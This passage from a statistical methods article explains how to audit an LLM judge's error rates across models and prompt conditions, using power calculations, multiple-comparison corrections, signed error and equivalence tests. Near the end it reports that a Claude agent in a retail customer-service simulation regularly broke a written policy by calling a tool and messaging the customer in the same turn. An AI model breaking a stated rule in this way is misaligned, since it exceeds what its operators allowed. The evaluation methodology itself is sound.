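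Expert mistakes like those in the previous section would have the same effect in the audit of Models A and B. The experts read 326 of Model B's unflagged outputs, which contain 1.3 missed failures on average. If the experts wrongly call 1% of acceptable outputs failures, they will also report about three false ones, and the judge's sensitivity on B will appear to be about 31% instead of 60%.

In its review of cervical screening, the USPSTF, the US panel that advises on preventive care, accepted a study's estimate of sensitivity only if doctors had examined at least a random sample of the women who tested negative. Even with such a sample, *Comparative accuracy of cervical cancer screening strategies in healthy asymptomatic women*, a later meta-analysis, warns that the correction may not even move the estimate in the right direction, because the reasons why some patients go unexamined are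 complex. In the German study, 175 of the 711 women with a positive test refused the examination. An audit of AI outputs has no refusals, so the correction is safer there, provided that the experts label every output drawn for them. If they skip the long or confusing ones, the same problem returns.

### How many failures a test of sensitivity needs

In the audit, Model A fails 2% of the time and Model B 1%. The judge catches 80% of A's failures and 60% of B's. Suppose the evaluator has n failures from each model and tests whether the judge's sensitivity is the same for both.

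If they were equal, at their average of 0.70, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / n). The test rejects equality at the 5% level when the observed difference is more than 1.96 times this. With the true sensitivities, the standard error is √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n). For 80% of samples to pass the threshold, the true difference has to exceed it by 0.84 of these standard errors. Solving for n gives

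n = (1.96 × √0.42 + 0.84 × √0.40)² / 0.20² = 81.2,

or 82 failures per model. Finding them takes about 82 / 0.02 = 4,100 random labels for Model A and 82 / 0.01 = 8,200 for Model B. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and needs about 91 failures per model, or 4,550 and 9,100 labels. The experts would be reading nearly all of B's 10,000 outputs.

With 400 random labels per model, the experts would find about 8 failures from A and 4 from B. Fisher's test can then detect that the judge is better on A only if the judge catches all 8 of A's failures and at most one of B's, or 7 of A's and none of B's. The chance of either result is 3.9%, which is lower than the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows when nothing differs. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about a 20-point gap.

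The table gives the approximate chance that Fisher's test detects the same gap, 80% versus 60%, when both models have the same failure rate and the sample contains the expected number of failures.

| Failure rate of both models | 400 labels per model | 1,000 labels per model | 4,000 labels per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 19% | 74% |
| 5% | 19% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 40% | 84% | over 99% |

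Power here depends only on the number of failures in the sample. Samples of 400 labels at a 5% failure rate and 1,000 labels at a 2% rate both contain about 20 failures, so both have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the gap.

Medical researchers plan for samples of this size. The study behind *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* was designed to detect an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%, the same gap as in the audit, for a disease that affects 0.8% of women. The researchers calculated that they needed more than 25,500 women for a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

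Every woman in that study took all the tests, so the number of diseased women was the same for each test and cancels when one sensitivity is divided by another. If one test catches 80 cases and another catches 60 in the same women, the first is a third more sensitive, however many cases both missed. An evaluator can compare two judges on one model in the same way, labelling only the outputs that at least one judge flagged. With one judge and two models, each model has its own number of failures, which doesn't cancel, so the evaluator also has to label unflagged outputs.

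### Why specificity is so much easier

*Estimation of sensitivity and specificity arising from validity studies with incomplete designs* (Reichenheim and Ponce de Leon, 2002) gives an invented example with 5,000 people, 2% of whom have a disease. The test is positive in 570 people. The table compares a study that checks all 5,000 for the disease with one that checks everyone who tested positive but only about a quarter of the others.

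| People checked | Standard error of sensitivity | Standard error of specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 4.0 points | 0.43 points |
| 570 positive and 1,140 negative | 7.4 points | 0.43 points |

Leaving out 3,290 people with negative tests nearly doubles the uncertainty about sensitivity. It has no visible effect on specificity because the researchers can infer, without checking each person, that nearly all of them are healthy.

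The same reasoning lets an evaluator estimate a judge's false-positive rate almost entirely from flagged outputs:

false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − failure rate).

The verdicts give the flag rate, and labels on flagged outputs give the precision. The failure rate is unknown, but it hardly affects the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If Model B's failure rate were 3% instead of 1%, the false-positive rate on its outputs would be 1.02% instead of 1.00%.

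Suppose the experts label 100 flagged outputs from each model. About 65 of A's and 62 of B's are acceptable, which gives false-positive rates of about 3.0% and 1.0%. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 0.28 points, including chance variation in the flag rates, so it is about seven standard errors from zero. Roughly a dozen flagged labels per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the experts labeled randomly chosen outputs instead, they would need about 780 per model for the same chance, because most of the labels would go to outputs that the judge passed.

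The same 200 labels also show that the judge caught about 160 of A's failures and 60 of B's, but they give no information about how many it missed. In the 800-label audit, the experts also read 321 of A's unflagged outputs and 326 of B's, each representing about 30 others. The next table shows how the estimated sensitivity depends on the number of failures they find among these unflagged outputs, if the labels on flagged outputs come out as expected.

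| Missed failures found in one model's sample | Chance of this | Estimated sensitivity on A | Estimated sensitivity on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 35% | 84% | 67% |
| 2 | 23% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 64% | 40% |

The true values are 80% and 60%, and neither appears in any row. In about a quarter of audits, the judge would appear more sensitive on B than on A.

### Reading more unflagged outputs

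Labeling more unflagged outputs is the most reliable remedy because it needs no new assumptions. By the standard-error formula, the evaluator needs about 20 missed failures from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Only about one in 240 unflagged outputs is a missed failure, so this takes nearly 5,000 unflagged labels per model, or about 10,000 labels in total with the flagged ones. Random sampling needs 12,300. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs to label therefore reduces the number of labels needed by about a fifth for sensitivity, compared with almost all of them for specificity.

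A finer judge score can reduce the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, the judge came close to flagging 1,000 of A's unflagged outputs, and these contained 30 of the 40 missed failures. Sampling them at a higher rate would reduce the number of labels needed for A's unflagged outputs by about 44%. If the 1,000 outputs contained all 40 missed failures, the reduction would be about 90%.

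The estimate stays valid even if the score is poor, as long as the experts read some of the outputs that the judge passed confidently. An evaluator who reads only the borderline outputs would find 30 of the missed failures and estimate A's sensitivity at 84%. If the judge had passed all 40 missed failures confidently, the estimate would be 100%. A judge's developers probably most need to know about the failures it passes confidently, and its own score can't help them find those.

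A second judge of a different kind could help to find missed failures. The study of dual-stained cytology took this idea furthest. Each woman had three tests, and the researchers assumed that women who were negative on all three had a nearly zero chance of disease, so they could report sensitivities without examining those women.

In the German data, the reviewers found no disease in 250 women who were negative on both tests. That result alone is compatible with a disease rate of up to 1.2%, or about 88 cases among the 7,372 women in that group, nearly twice the 46 cases that the tests caught. Doctors have good reason from outside the sample to think the true number is far smaller, because the disease rarely develops without the virus. We have no similar knowledge to guarantee that failures missed by two language models are rare. Judges that learned from similar text may well miss the same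 failures, so the experts should still check a sample of the outputs that every judge passed.

### Sets of known failures

An evaluator can assemble a set in which failures are common instead of searching for rare ones. The failures might come from prompts meant to provoke them, from user complaints or from earlier versions of the model. Once experts have confirmed 91 failures from each model, the judge can assess them all at almost no cost, and Fisher's test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

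This works only if the judge catches the same share of the collected failures as of those that occur in normal use. Suppose failures are either blatant or subtle, and the judge catches 95% of blatant ones and 40% of subtle ones on both models. If 73% of A's failures in normal use are blatant but only 36% of B's are, the judge's sensitivity is 80% on A and 60% on B, as in the audit. Provocative prompts might produce mostly blatant failures, say 90% for both models. The judge would then catch about 90% of the failures in each set. The evaluator would find no difference and might use one correction for both models, even though the judge misses 40% of B's failures in normal use and only 20% of A's.

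Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of failure would reveal the pattern. Combining those figures into one sensitivity per model requires knowing how common each kind is in normal use, and estimating that again takes ordinary failures. The set is more useful for identifying which kinds of failures the judge misses than for measuring how many it misses.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a more principled way to make a failure common after safety training has made it very rare. Their method measures how that training changed the model's next-word probabilities, then pushes them the other way until failures are frequent. In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. A batch of 1,024 outputs generated with the method contained 124 failures, while 2,000 ordinary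 outputs typically contained none.

The evaluator then has to estimate the original model's failure rate. They can measure how fast the failure rate changes along the path and extrapolate, or weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the amplified one. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, Reichherzer and colleagues could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

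They estimate failure rates, not judge error, but the same weights could in principle be used to estimate a judge's sensitivity on ordinary failures from its results on amplified ones. This requires the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside auditor often lacks. The amplified model must also produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Weighting worked best on short expressions, where failures took a single form. On longer code, amplification did not always reproduce every form, and some weighted estimates were far off. Very uneven weights would also recreate the problem with the cervical biopsies, because a few failures would account for most of the total.

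### Setting limits on the judge's error

An evaluator who cannot measure sensitivity precisely may still be able to rule out some values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such limits into the estimate. The method uses the counts from a random labelled sample and the judge's verdicts on all the other outputs. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make these data most probable, while keeping sensitivity and the false-positive rate within set ranges. To set the range for sensitivity, it adds one imaginary caught failure and one imaginary missed failure to the labelled counts, then takes the middle 75% of the values that remain plausible.

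The limits keep the estimate from reaching implausible error rates when labels are scarce. Among methods that don't group outputs by judge confidence, using these limits reduced the mean squared error of the failure rate by up to about 9% compared with the others.

Limits of this kind don't help to compare sensitivities, because they are calculated from the same few failures. Suppose 400 random labels per model contain 8 failures from A, of which the judge caught 6, and 4 from B, of which it caught 2. The 75% range for sensitivity is then 53% to 86% on A and 27% to 73% on B, so the two overlap widely. A 75% range also misses the true value about a quarter of the time. Comparing two models involves four error rates, and if their ranges were independent, all four would contain the true values only about a third of the time. The resulting bias may be acceptable when estimating one failure rate,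 but limits that are wrong in different directions for two models could create a difference between them or hide one.

Limits from outside knowledge are more useful, and the method allows for them. Suppose earlier audits make the evaluator confident that the judge catches between 50% and 90% of the failures of any similar model. Labels on flagged outputs show that it caught about 160 of A's failures, so A has between 178 and 320 in total. It caught about 60 of B's, so B has between 67 and 120. B's highest possible total is below A's lowest, so the evaluator can conclude that B fails less often without having measured the judge's sensitivity on either model.

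Given the same counts, that conclusion would reverse only if the judge caught more than 160/60, or about 2.7, times as large a share of A's failures as of B's. With 100 flagged labels per model, the 95% interval for this threshold runs from about 1.8 to 4.0. The true ratio of the sensitivities in the audit is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, which is well below the threshold. An evaluator who knows only that the judge catches at least 60% of each model's failures can rule out a ratio above 1/0.60, or 1.67, which is enough here to show which model is better, though not by how much.

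## Checking the comparison itself in an audit of 288 responses

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared six prompt conditions rather than models and took the reference labels from another language model rather than from experts. An audit of several models raises the same design questions: how many outputs to label in each group, whether the judge errs equally often in every group, and how much any difference in error rates distorts the comparison.

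Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Some prompts only asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others insisted that the invented film was real. A response counted as a failure if it made a specific unsupported claim about the invented thing. The judge was a set of fixed rules that passed ambiguous responses to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral Large 3 supplied the reference labels. MiniMax M3 agreed with Mistral on 94 of the 96 responses that both rated in this audit, but both could be wrong where they agree.

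### One good score and six false-positive rates

The audit took 48 responses from each condition, eight per model.

| Condition | Failures caught | Failures missed | False flags | Correct passes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Soft cue | 7 | 3 | 1 | 37 | 2.6% |
| Neutral | 23 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 4.0% |
| Existence | 15 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 9.4% |
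| Confidence | 20 | 0 | 5 | 23 | 17.9% |
| Authority | 28 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 5.0% |
| All | 120 | 4 | 18 | 146 | 11.0% |

AI researchers often summarise a judge's accuracy with its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false flags + missed).

The judge's F1 here is 240 / 262, or 0.916, which most researchers would accept as good. But F1 pools all the conditions, so it cannot show that the judge wrongly flagged a third of the acceptable responses in one condition and one in 38 in another. F1 also depends on the sample. In a separate audit of 550 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, the same judge had an F1 of 0.669.

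### Testing six rates at once

An overall test checks whether all six false-positive rates could be equal. It measures how many standard errors each condition's rate lies from a common value and adds up the squares. With six conditions, the total exceeds 11.07 only about 5% of the time if the true rates are equal. Crayton obtained 9.10 (p = 0.105), so the audit did not establish that the rates differ.

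That result depends heavily on how the test estimates the standard errors.

| Version of the overall test | Total | p |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors calculated as if all rates were equal | 16.9 | 0.005 |
| A separate standard error for each condition | 12.1 | 0.03 |
| Crayton's regression, adjusted for model and clustered by question | 9.1 | 0.105 |

Clustering matters because the 164 acceptable responses came from only 102 questions. If something about one invented film misleads the judge, it may wrongly flag several responses about that film, and those flags are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group of related items as one observation if the items always agree, as separate observations if they are unrelated, and as something in between otherwise. Without clustered standard errors, intervals for a model's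 score are usually too narrow. Intervals for a comparison between conditions can instead be too wide, because errors that a question causes in both conditions cancel.

However, the method needs plenty of data, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors can fail in small samples. Three of the six conditions had only one false flag each, which is very little data for estimating a variance. The three p-values are each reliable only to a rough order of magnitude at best, but together they make unequal rates look more likely than the p-value of 0.105 does alone.

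### Fifteen pairs and Holm's correction

Six conditions make 15 pairs. If all the true rates were equal and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than one in three. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. The evaluator sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 15, the next by 14 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The evaluator concludes that the rates differ for every pair before that point. The correction is never less powerful than multiplying all the p-values by 15.

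The largest gap was between Spontaneous and Soft cue, at 32.5 points after adjusting for the models. Its p-value was the smallest of any pair, but it was 0.157 after correction (about 0.0105 before), so no pair passed. Fisher's test on the raw counts for these two conditions gives 0.0021, or 0.031 after correcting for the 15 pairs, but it ignores the clustering and the mix of models. Because the choice of test can change the result, an evaluator should choose it before seeing the counts. Comparing nine models instead of six conditions would involve 36 pairs, and the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0014 before correction.

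Crayton calculates that future audits would need about 20 acceptable responses per condition to detect a gap as large as the biggest one observed, and 292 to detect a 10-point gap between rates of about 20% and 30%. These figures match the usual calculation for an 80% chance of detection with one test and independent responses. The figure of 20 is too low, because this audit already had 21 and 38 acceptable responses in the two conditions and the largest of 15 observed gaps probably exceeds the true one. Allowing for 15 tests raises the two figures to about 35 and 530.

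Those numbers count only acceptable responses. In this audit, 57% of responses were acceptable, so finding 292 per condition would take about 510 labels in each, or more than 3,000 in total. Comparing sensitivity would take even more labels, because the judge missed only four failures in the whole audit.

### Signed error

An evaluator who cares about the comparison can measure its distortion directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity first. The flagged responses are the caught failures plus the false flags. The true failures are the caught failures plus the missed ones. Subtracting one from the other cancels the caught failures, which leaves the signed error:

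signed error = (false flags − missed failures) / responses = flag rate − failure rate.

Subtracting the signed error of one group from that of another gives

difference in signed error = difference in flag rates − difference in failure rates.

The right-hand side is the measured difference minus the true one, so the difference in signed error is exactly the distortion of the comparison.

| Condition | Failure rate by reference labels | Flag rate | Signed error |
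|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 56.3% | 70.8% | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 20.8% | 16.7% | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 47.9% | 50.0% | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 33.3% | 37.5% | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 41.7% | 52.1% | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 58.3% | 60.4% | +2.1 points |

According to the judge, Spontaneous responses failed 10.4 points more often than Authority responses. According to the reference labels, they failed 2.1 points less often. The distortion is 12.5 points, the difference between +14.6 and +2.1. (The reference labels differ by a single response, 27 failures against 28, so this is an illustration and not a finding about the two prompts.)

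Equal sensitivity and specificity do not make the distortion zero. In terms of the error rates,

signed error = false-positive rate − (1 − J) × failure rate.

If the judge has the same error rates on both groups, the false-positive rate cancels and the distortion is −(1 − J) times the true difference, which is the shrinkage described in the opening section. This distortion is zero only if the groups' failure rates are also equal or the judge is perfect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) also splits the distortion into a part from unequal error rates and a part from this shrinkage.

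Testing the distortion also takes far fewer labels than testing sensitivity. In the audit of Models A and B, which fail 2% and 1% of the time, the evaluator knows the flag rates of all 20,000 outputs, so the only uncertain part of the distortion is the difference in failure rates. With 800 well-placed labels, the evaluator can estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.54 points. The distortion is 1.95 points, or 3.6 standard errors, so the audit has about a 95% chance of detecting it but almost no chance of detecting the 20-point gap in sensitivity. The same allocation of labels is best for estimating both the difference in failure rates and how much the judge distorts it.

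### The same cases under both prompts

Crayton next took 300 matched cases, each consisting of one model's answer to one question, and continued each with four follow-up prompts. Both reference models rated all 1,200 responses. The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The Certainty-only prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the Confidence prompt also stated that the invented thing existed and asked for an unhedged answer. The Existence×Directness prompt told the model to assume that the invented thing existed and answer directly. The table gives differences in failure rates in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

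| Contrast | Judge | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 | Distortion, judge minus Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) |

Three-quarters of the apparent effect of the Certainty-only prompt was judge error. The interval in the third column shows whether a prompt had an effect, and the interval in the last column shows whether the judge measured that effect accurately. For Certainty-only, the judge overstated an effect that the reference labels could not distinguish from zero. Confidence had a real effect, which the judge also overstated.

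The 7.0-point distortion is somewhat less certain than its interval suggests, because Holm's correction for three contrasts raises the implied p-value from about 0.017 to about 0.05. But the estimate doesn't depend on which reference model is used, since the true contrast is 2.3 points with either one. The 4.3-point distortion does depend on the choice of rater, and would be only 0.6 points against MiniMax's labels.

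Even with accurate labels, a comparison between prompts is invalid if the prompts ask for different things. Crayton rejected the contrast between the Authority and Existence conditions, despite a clear difference in the reference labels, because the Existence prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, while the same answer would count as a failure under the Authority prompt. Comparisons between models can also mislead if the judge and the reference apply different standards. Li compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on simulated retail customer service. GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude's under the official scoring, but 17.8 points higher according to one judge, GPT-6 Sol. Claude's agent regularly called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the official scoring did not penalize. The judge cited that rule in nearly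 a third of the cases where it failed a successful Claude conversation.

### Correcting each condition separately

An evaluator without reference labels for the matched cases could apply the error-rate correction to each condition, using the sensitivity and specificity from the balanced audit. Crayton tried this on the contrast between Confidence and Neutral.

| | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate | By reference labels |
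|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.7% | 100% | 96.0% | 37.2% | 40.0% |
| Confidence | 51.0% | 100% | 82.1% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| Difference | +11.3 points | – | – | +3.2 points | +7.0 points |

The corrected difference is about as far from the reference value as the uncorrected one, but in the opposite direction. Its 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. Labelling the 300 pairs directly gave an interval less than a third as wide. Nearly half of the correction's variance comes from the judge's specificity under the Confidence prompt, which was estimated from only 28 acceptable responses. The interval also allows for the possibility that the true sensitivity is below 100%.

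More calibration labels would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that error rates from the 288 responses apply to the 300 matched cases. The matched cases were follow-ups to an earlier reply, and not all of their prompts appeared in the first audit.

### When matched prompts save labels

Labelling both groups' outputs for the same prompts helps because some prompts are hard for both groups. If one sample contains many hard prompts, so does the other, and their effect cancels in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes this as extra statistical power with no downside. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and matched prompts usually make the covariance positive.

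For yes-or-no labels, there is a simpler form. A prompt on which both models fail, or neither does, contributes nothing to the difference, so

variance per prompt = share of prompts on which exactly one model fails − (difference in failure rates)².

The gain therefore depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts. The table shows this for Models A and B with 400 random prompts, which take 800 labels.

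| Share of B's failures on prompts where A also fails | Variance compared with separate prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as expected by chance | 100% | 0.86 points |
| 50% | 67% | 0.71 points |
| 100% | 34% | 0.50 points |

Real systems often fail on the same items. In Li's study of 35 coding agents on 250 software issues, with automated tests as the reference, the outcomes of successive versions had a typical correlation of about 0.6, so pairing would cut the variance by roughly 60%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that on six machine-translation datasets, using separate source texts for the two systems instead of the same ones raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

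The gain was smaller, 11% to 167%, when they also used automatic scores, because the scores already accounted for some of the difficulty the systems share. Pairing also reduces how much a judge can narrow the interval. When Li labelled both versions' patches for 80 issues, the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide from labels alone and 14.2 points with PPI++.

Matching adds little precision when failures are rare and occur more or less at random. In the audit, sampling by verdict without matching gave a standard error of 0.54 points, which is lower than random matched prompts would give unless nearly all of B's failures occur on prompts where A also fails. An evaluator could combine the two methods by grouping prompts according to whether the judge flagged both outputs, one or neither. But Li tried sampling more heavily where the verdicts disagreed, and at 80 issues the intervals were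 slightly wider than those from random pairs with PPI++.

Matched prompts also do not solve the problem of testing sensitivity. McNemar's test compares the judge's verdicts on prompts where both models fail. Suppose there are 40 such prompts, and the judge catches only A's failure on 10 of them and only B's on 2. If the judge were equally sensitive to both models' failures, each of those 12 prompts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have a probability of 0.039. The comparison is fair because the prompts are identical, but it needs shared failures, and 400 random prompts contain only two if half of B's failures coincide with A's.

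The matched comparison is very informative where failures are common. Li's three judges saw only the issue and the patch, and they missed between 2% and 95% of an agent's failures, depending on the agent and the judge. On the same issues, they missed failures by the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the weaker half. Stronger agents may write wrong patches that look more convincing, but the data cannot establish the cause.

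### Showing that the distortion is small

Even a p-value of 1 does not show that a judge treats two groups alike. In the balanced audit, Fisher's test comparing the false-positive rates for Existence (3 in 32) and Authority (1 in 20) gave p = 1.000, yet the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about −15 to +20 percentage points.

An equivalence test can tell a negligible difference from an inconclusive result, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026). Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the usual procedure:

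1. Choose the largest distortion that would not matter, for example 5 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a distortion of +5 points or more, and separately whether they rule out −5 points or less, each at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that the distortion is tolerable only if both tests succeed.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test uses 5% on one side. Applied to Crayton's matched cases, with the 90% intervals worked out from the published 95% ones:

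| Contrast | Distortion (90% interval) | Different from zero at the 5% level | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +7.0 (+2.2 to +11.8) | Yes | Not shown |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +4.3 (+0.9 to +7.7) | Yes | Not shown |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | +0.3 (−2.8 to +3.4) | No | Yes |

With a large sample, an evaluator can detect a distortion and also show that it is small enough to tolerate. A small sample usually supports neither conclusion, in which case the evaluator has learned little.

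The tolerance must be based on the decision that depends on the comparison. If a company will switch models only for a measured improvement of at least 5 points, a distortion of up to 2 points could change the size of the improvement but not its direction. Crayton advises setting the tolerance before seeing any results and offers no universal value. The 5-point tolerance in the table was set after the results were seen, so the last row is weaker evidence than a planned test would be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) suggests saying in such cases that the data rule out effects beyond a certain size, here about 3.4 points, but do not establish equivalence.

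The number of matched cases needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true distortion is zero, is

cases = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / tolerance)².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, so that both succeed 80% of the time. For Confidence minus Neutral, the published interval implies a standard error of 2.1 points with 300 cases, or a standard deviation of about 36 points per case, including the effect of clustering. A tolerance of 5 points would therefore require 8.57 × (36.2 / 5)², or about 450 cases and 900 labels. A tolerance of 2 points would require about 2,800 cases. If the true distortion were 2 points instead of zero, even the 5-point tolerance would require about 900 cases.

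*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives smaller samples but only a 60% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. One comparison of two compressed versions of the same model would need about 3,780 test items for an 80% chance of passing, rather than Singh's 2,730. Almost nobody in that field runs the test, which is the larger problem. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, none stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

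Passing every comparison becomes harder as the number of comparisons grows, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes for judges that must pass a separate test in every group. If each of three independent contrasts has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only about half the time. An evaluator who needs all of them to pass does not have to correct the p-values, but does need more labels for each contrast. Once every matched case has a reference label, the evaluator can report the difference from those labels and ignore the judge for those cases. An equivalence test is worth the extra labels only if the judge's verdicts will decide further comparisons that experts will not check.
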